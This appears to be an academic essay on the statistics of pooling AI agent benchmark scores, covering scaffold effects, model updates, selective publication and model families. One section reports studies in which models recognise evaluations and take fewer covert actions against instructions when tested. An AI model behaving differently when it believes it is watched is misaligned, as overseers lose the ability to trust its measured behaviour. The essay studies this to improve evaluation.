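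Some abilities might not appear in any set-up that an evaluator tries, perhaps because the necessary tool doesn't exist yet or because the model acts differently when tested. No run can detect such an ability, so the results look exactly like those of a model that lacks it. If a model fails a task in all 60 independent runs, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 5%, but only in set-ups like those used for the runs.

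## Where AI systems do not share one underlying process

The wind model could use the same Y for both instruments because the satellite and the NCEP map described one atmosphere, and measuring it did not change its behavior. Pooling AI evaluations this way requires an ability that exists apart from the scaffold, stays the same between tests and does not depend on being tested. It also requires published scores to be a fair sample of all scores, and old models to be a useful guide to new ones. None of these conditions holds exactly. Some violations only add noise, but others lead to a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

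### Models trained in their makers' scaffolds

Separating a model's ability from the effect of its scaffold makes most sense when the two were built separately, but developers increasingly train them together. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025) describes GPT-5-Codex as a version of GPT-5 optimised for coding in Codex. The code editor company Cursor trained its model Composer 2 in the same scaffold its customers use, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that such training may already provide the fit that would otherwise require a custom scaffold for each model.

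A model's score can depend heavily on the scaffold it is paired with. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) trained a small model while a second model kept revising its tools. Removing those tools afterwards lowered scores by up to 7.7 points. In *CoTrace* (2026), a base model solved 34.7% of the software-repair tasks in SWE-bench Lite under a plain third-party scaffold. After fine-tuning on recorded solutions, it solved only 24.7% there, but 35.0% in the scaffold developed alongside it. The fine-tuned model ended 155 tasks without submitting a fix in the plain scaffold, compared with 64 in its own. Much of the drop in the plain scaffold came from these missing submissions, but a reader who saw only that scaffold's scores would conclude that fine-tuning had destroyed much of the model's ability.

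Other evidence suggests that skills carry over between scaffolds. *DCAS* (2026) found that planning habits learned in one scaffold transferred to scaffolds not used in training. The training method may also matter. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), a model trained to imitate recorded runs produced a valid submission 17.7% of the time in one unfamiliar scaffold, while a version trained by reinforcement learning did so 83.9% of the time.

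Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on runs from four scaffolds, using two ways of calculating rewards. The average gains were 0.48 and 0.77 points in those four scaffolds, and −0.03 and 0.13 points, indistinguishable from zero, in a fifth that the model had not seen. Because the gains were small even in the four training scaffolds, the study is weak evidence about models that learn much more from training. The choice of scaffold affected solve rates far more than training did, with averages ranging from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands.

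Statistical models like that of Hardy and colleagues allow for interactions between AI models and scaffolds, but assume that these average zero. This assumption fails if makers' scaffolds favour their own models and most published scores come from models run in their maker's scaffold. If this advantage is 5 points, the fit will attribute it to the models' ability, and a model whose maker has no scaffold will look 5 points worse than it should.

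Adding a term for the own-scaffold advantage can correct this, if some teams also run each model in the other maker's scaffold. Here are invented scores for such a swap:

| | Maker A's scaffold | Maker B's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 58 |
| Model B | 60 | 62 |

Model A scores 12 points higher in its own scaffold than in model B's, and model B scores 2 points higher in its own than in model A's. The difference in quality between the scaffolds raises one of these gains and lowers the other by the same amount, so it cancels when we average them, leaving an own-scaffold advantage of (12 + 2) / 2 = 7 points. With only two makers, the 7 points could also be an ordinary interaction between model and scaffold, so a reliable estimate needs many such swaps.

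Li and colleagues ran Claude Code only with Claude and Codex only with GPT-6 Astra. On their three benchmarks, Claude Opus 5 scored 5 to 8 points higher in Claude Code than its average over four other scaffolds, while Astra in Codex scored between 0.6 points below and 1.8 points above its own average. These results don't show whether Claude Code suits Claude particularly well or is a good scaffold for any model.

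Developers could also reduce the problem by training models in many scaffolds. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model trained in one scaffold learns that scaffold's format for using tools, its way of arranging past messages and its rules for stopping. KAT-Coder-V2.5's developers therefore used several scaffolds, including Claude Code and OpenHands. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes building small scaffolds with interchangeable parts for the same purpose.

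Training a model in many scaffolds helps, though perhaps not enough to make scaffolds irrelevant. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model trained this way scored 37.2% in Claude Code, only about 1 point above the best of four versions trained in one scaffold each, which scored 28.6% to 36.1%. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a development version of KAT-Coder-V2.5 beat an untuned Qwen model on SWE-bench Verified by 3.4 points in Claude Code but trailed it by 0.4 in OpenHands. With 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the change in ranking could be chance.

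### Seven models, one output

In some benchmarks, the scaffold does so much that the choice of model hardly affects the result. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* examines ComtradeBench, where a system must download trade records page by page, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit a clean file. In the standard scaffold, fixed code does all of this and the model only fills in a template. The researchers ran seven models, from Llama 3.3 70B to Claude Fable 5, on five versions of one task. On every version, all seven submitted byte-identical files. On the published leaderboard, a script with no AI model scored 96.8, and two frontier models tied at 97.5.

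The problem was harder to notice because the scoring program checked a submission's format and activity log but not whether its records were correct, so invented records scored as well as correct ones. The researchers then gave the models control of every step and scored the records themselves. Four models scored 1, GPT-4o scored 0.4 and the other two scored 0. Correcting the scoring without changing the scaffold would have left all seven models tied.

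The new scores also reflect more than ability. Llama collected about 83% of the records when a scaffold handled the paging and the final file, but submitted an empty file when it had to write the file itself. Its score of zero is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles failed requests, which the benchmark was designed to test.

A hierarchical fit to the original results would estimate the variance between models as zero. That estimate is correct for these systems but wrong for the models' ability, and pooling would carry the error into comparisons based on other benchmarks. If two models are 2 units of log-odds apart on one benchmark, and a Rasch fit pools it with an equally long benchmark on which the scaffold forces a tie, the estimated gap shrinks to about 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index is less vulnerable to this error because it gives each benchmark its own slope. A benchmark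 on which all models tie can get a slope near zero, and then it has almost no influence on the estimates.

Under the study's proposed rule, a score is about the model only if the model makes the decisions that the benchmark is meant to test. If it doesn't, the evaluator can hand those decisions back to the model or report the score as a result for the whole system. The evaluator can check this with little effort by replacing the model with a simple script. If the script scores about as well as the models do, the benchmark cannot rank the models.

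### One name, several models

Two scores for a hosted model, which users reach through its maker's servers, may come from different weights. When OpenAI made GPT-5-Codex available to developers in September 2025, it said in *Codex 升級全新登場* (2025) that it would regularly update the underlying model. The name stays the same, so a leaderboard may combine results from several versions.

Faults in the servers can have a similar effect. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic traced several weeks of degraded answers to three such faults. One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It misrouted 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour, and later requests in an affected conversation tended to go to the same wrong server.

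Sometimes another model does part of the work, as when a safety filter switches Claude Fable 5's tasks to Opus 4.8. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by sending every request to the model's own maker and turning off fallbacks. Even so, when DeepSeek V4 Pro ran under the openJiuwen scaffold, a different DeepSeek model processed the images in four of the 99 ALE-CLI tasks. Four tasks can change the ALE-CLI score by up to 4 points, and openJiuwen is only 0.4 points behind the best scaffold for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the substitution could have decided which scaffold came first.

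If a model is updated between evaluations, a fit that ignores dates will attribute the resulting change in scores to something else. If a team tests one scaffold in March and another in June, and an update in May improves the model by 3 points, the second scaffold will appear 3 points better than it is. Testing both scaffolds in both months would prevent this bias, though the update would then look like run-to-run noise.

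To detect a change, an evaluator can rerun a fixed set of tasks at intervals. The difficulty of the tasks cancels in the comparison, leaving only run-to-run variance. With 200 tasks, r runs per task on each date, and the within-task variance of 0.06 used earlier, the standard error of the change is

√(2 × 0.06 / (200r))

This is 2.4 points with one run per task and 1.1 points with five, so five runs would usually reveal a 3-point change. The evaluator should also rerun an open-weight model on their own hardware. If its score changes by a similar amount, the cause is probably the tasks, the scaffold or a website they depend on, rather than an update to the hosted model.

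Evaluations of the same open-weights model may not test identical systems if outside companies run it, because they may store the weights at different numerical precision. In the ComtradeBench study, one provider ran Llama at 16-bit precision and another at 8-bit. Llama scored zero with both providers when it controlled every step, so we can't tell from those scores whether the lower precision hurt its performance.

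### Tests that change behaviour

An AI model may behave differently because it is being tested, whereas a satellite does not change the wind it measures. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) lists awareness of evaluation among the problems most benchmarks face. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing.

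When a model recognises a test, the result is biased only if the model behaves differently because of it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that awareness of being evaluated led the models it tested to take fewer covert actions against instructions. Both studies used models from 2025, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current models.

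Repeating the evaluations does not average out the effect of being tested, because every run is a test. Suppose a model behaves safely 90% of the time in ordinary use and 95% of the time in tests. Its successor is no safer in ordinary use but recognises more tests, and scores 99%. A pooled analysis would show an improvement of 4 percentage points, with a narrow interval if there were enough runs. Each score is the sum of ordinary behaviour and the effect of being tested, and the scores alone cannot separate the two.

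The best repair is to compare test results with records of ordinary use, where privacy rules allow, and add a discrepancy term for the difference. The term needs a wide prior for new models, since the difference seen in older models may not carry over. Without such records, the evaluator can only claim to have measured behaviour under test.

Published tests can also change later models. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified after finding evidence that frontier models could produce the reference solutions from memory. In a pooled fit, the memorised answers would count as ability. Fresh or private tasks avoid this, and Cursor built a private benchmark from its engineers' coding sessions. But outsiders can't inspect that benchmark, and Cursor uses it to promote its model.

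### Scores selected for publication

Spatial statisticians have studied a similar problem under the name preferential sampling. It occurs when the choice of where to measure depends on the values there, as when officials put most air monitors in places they expect to be polluted. Diggle, Menezes and Su (2010), in *Geostatistical Inference under Preferential Sampling*, modelled the choice of sites together with the measurements. If S(x) is the quantity at location x, the density of sites there is proportional to

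exp(βS(x))

When β is zero, the choice of sites is unrelated to the values. If S varies normally across the region with variance σ², the average at the sampled sites is too high by βσ². With β = 0.5 and σ² = 4, the error is 2 units however many sites there are. An ordinary map would also be misleading in the gaps, because it fills them using the high readings nearby. Diggle and colleagues' method can correct for this by treating the gaps as evidence of low values. They found strong evidence of preferential sampling in a 1997 survey of lead pollution in Galicia, Spain.

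Laboratories can select scores in a similar way. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between pairs of answers, and publish only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and had independent errors, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so part of any gain from choosing the best one is genuine.

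Choosing which scaffold's score to report can also favour a competitor. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports the better score from two scaffolds for the rival models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, but runs Cognition's own models in a single scaffold. The comparison therefore mixes two rules for choosing a score. Liu and Han point out that a leaderboard where each team picks its own scaffold ranks those choices along with the models.

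Partial pooling pulls high scores towards the average. This would correct them enough if the analyst knew the average and spread of all the versions tested. An analyst who estimates these from published scores sees only the versions that scored best, so the estimated average is too high and the correction is too small.

The spatial method is hard to transfer for the same reason. Analysts mapping pollution know which places have no monitor, whereas the results a company withholds don't appear on a leaderboard. Leaderboards could fix this by publishing every result, or at least the number of versions tested, so that analysts could model the published score as the highest of that many scores. A company could also choose a version using one set of tasks or votes and report that version's score on another set.

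### Relatives and newcomers

Most of the statistical models discussed so far treat AI models as independent draws from one population, but many AI models are related. Composer 2 was made by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. KAT-Coder-V2.5's developers trained five specialised models and then trained a single model to match their outputs (distillation). Hardy and colleagues' analysis treats even different effort levels of GPT-5 as independent models, although they probably share most of their strengths.

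Ignoring these relationships makes a fit overconfident. Suppose 54 models come from 18 families of three, and abilities within a family have a correlation of 0.8. For estimating the average ability of the population, they are worth only

54 / (1 + 2 × 0.8) = 21

independent models. The reported standard error would be too small by a factor of about 1.6. Relatives can also share faults, as climate models with common code do.

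A new training method creates the opposite problem, because it may produce a model that differs more from its predecessors than the fitted variance implies. In the pooled HAL analysis, the estimated variance between models was 0.61. Suppose a new method produces a model 1.5 log-odds units above the old average, and the first results have an error variance of 0.3. Partial pooling gives the new data a weight of 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.3) = 0.67, so the estimated advance is about 1.0, which is a third too low. The error shrinks as results accumulate, but it is largest just after release, when people are deciding whether the model is safe to use.

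A better process level would include release date, training method and family:

ability = trend for date and method + family effect + the model's own deviation

The fit would then pull an early estimate for Composer 2 towards Kimi K2.5 instead of towards the average of all models. The pull should not be too strong, because Cursor trained Composer 2 further on code to make it different. Distilled models are harder to place because they can have several parents, and companies often do not disclose which models theirs derive from.

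Past data don't help estimate the trend for a method that nobody has used before. Epoch AI could fit a separate line to reasoning models only once there were enough of them. Until there are enough models of a new kind, a much wider prior for the first one better reflects the uncertainty, even though it makes the estimate noisier.

### How far apart are two models?

When estimating wind, the distance between two places indicates how much a reading at one should affect the estimate at the other. AI models have no comparable measure of distance. Release dates give a trend, but two models released on the same day can be very different. Similarity of scores on shared benchmarks is more informative, but the analyst can calculate it only after testing both models.

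Ge and colleagues' additive model identifies models and scaffolds only by name, so it can't predict results for a new model or scaffold, however similar it is to a known one. Tasks are easier to compare because they have descriptions, tests and reference solutions. Ge and colleagues used these features to predict the difficulty of tasks that no system had attempted. On SWE-bench Verified, their predictions of success had an AUC of 0.841, compared with 0.718 for a baseline that ignored differences between tasks and an upper bound of 0.945.

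The features helped less on an unfamiliar benchmark than on new tasks in a familiar one. When Ge and colleagues hid all of SWE-bench Pro, their best AUC was 0.696, compared with a baseline of 0.571 and an upper bound of 0.913. The features closed a little over a third of the gap between the baseline and the upper bound for this unfamiliar benchmark, compared with about half for new tasks in a familiar one.

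*Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* measures the distance between two scaffolds by counting the components in which they differ, and uses the count to choose a varied set of scaffolds for training. But equal counts need not mean equal effects. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a single difference, the scaffold Pi's missing time limit, left 34 runs stuck on a final command that never finished.

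Using a bad distance can be worse than using none. Suppose a new model's ability has a prior variance of 1, and the analyst assumes a correlation of 0.8 with a "nearby" model whose ability is known exactly. The fit will report that this knowledge reduces the variance to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the true correlation is only 0.3, the actual error variance is

1 + 0.8² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.16

The estimate would have been more accurate without the neighbour, and the reported variance is less than a third of the true one.

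Analysts can test a proposed distance as geostatisticians do, by plotting the squared difference in results between pairs of models against the distance between them. If the differences do not grow with distance, the measure is useless for pooling. Holding out whole model families and predicting their results from the others is a stricter test, since a new model may have no close relatives in the data. If no measure passes, grouping models by known family is safer.

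### Good predictions from doubtful assumptions

Pooled estimates can still be useful. Hardy and colleagues' rankings matched results on four outside benchmarks better than simple averages did. In a second collection, the Harbor Index, they again found that pooling benchmarks made rankings more reliable. Such agreement would be surprising if the assumptions were badly wrong in every respect, and it suggests that the benchmarks share much of what they measure.

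This supports using pooled estimates to predict scores on similar benchmarks, at least for models that differ a lot. It is less helpful for close comparisons, since many neighbouring models in Hardy and colleagues' results are about equally likely to be in either order.

A successful prediction also does not show that the estimate measures ability. Outside benchmarks may have the same distortions, for example if models do best in their makers' scaffolds or companies publish only their best results. Suppose a pooled estimate and an outside score each consist of true ability with variance 3 and independent noise with variance 1. In the second row, both also include the same distortion, with variance 1.

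| | Correlation between estimate and outside score | Correlation between estimate and true ability |
|---|---|---|
| No shared distortion | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Shared distortion | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The distortion improves the predictions even though it makes the measurement less accurate. An outside check can detect it only if the check is free of the same distortion. For example, a benchmark run in a neutral scaffold could reveal that a system performs better in its own scaffold, but it would not reveal that the system behaves differently when tested.

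Jo and Wilson argue that an evaluator needs an explicit theory of capability, which states what a higher score is supposed to mean and which sources of variation count as noise. Otherwise, two people can draw different conclusions from the same answers without realising they are estimating different things.

One study tested seven open-weight models on eight types of task and interpreted the results under two theories. The first assumes that each task requires certain skills, such as social reasoning, and the second adds knowledge of the world. The same answers produced markedly higher scores for social reasoning under the second theory, because poor film recommendations could be attributed to missing knowledge instead. Simple averages and item response theory ranked the models in mostly the same order, so the choice of theory may affect the meaning of a score more than the ranking.

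Jo and Wilson argue that an explicit theory clarifies what a score predicts, in response to the view that predicting real-world results matters more than interpreting scores. They accept that performance in use may be the final test. They propose an evaluation card on which the evaluator states what capability means, how the tasks are structured, and which factors were varied or held fixed. Where possible, the evaluator also repeats the analysis under another theory.

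Someone choosing a model for work that closely resembles the benchmarks can rely on a pooled prediction without a theory of what ability is. Comparing a model with a safety threshold takes more theory, because it requires knowing what the model could do in a better scaffold and what it will do outside a test. Agreement with another benchmark is weak evidence about either.
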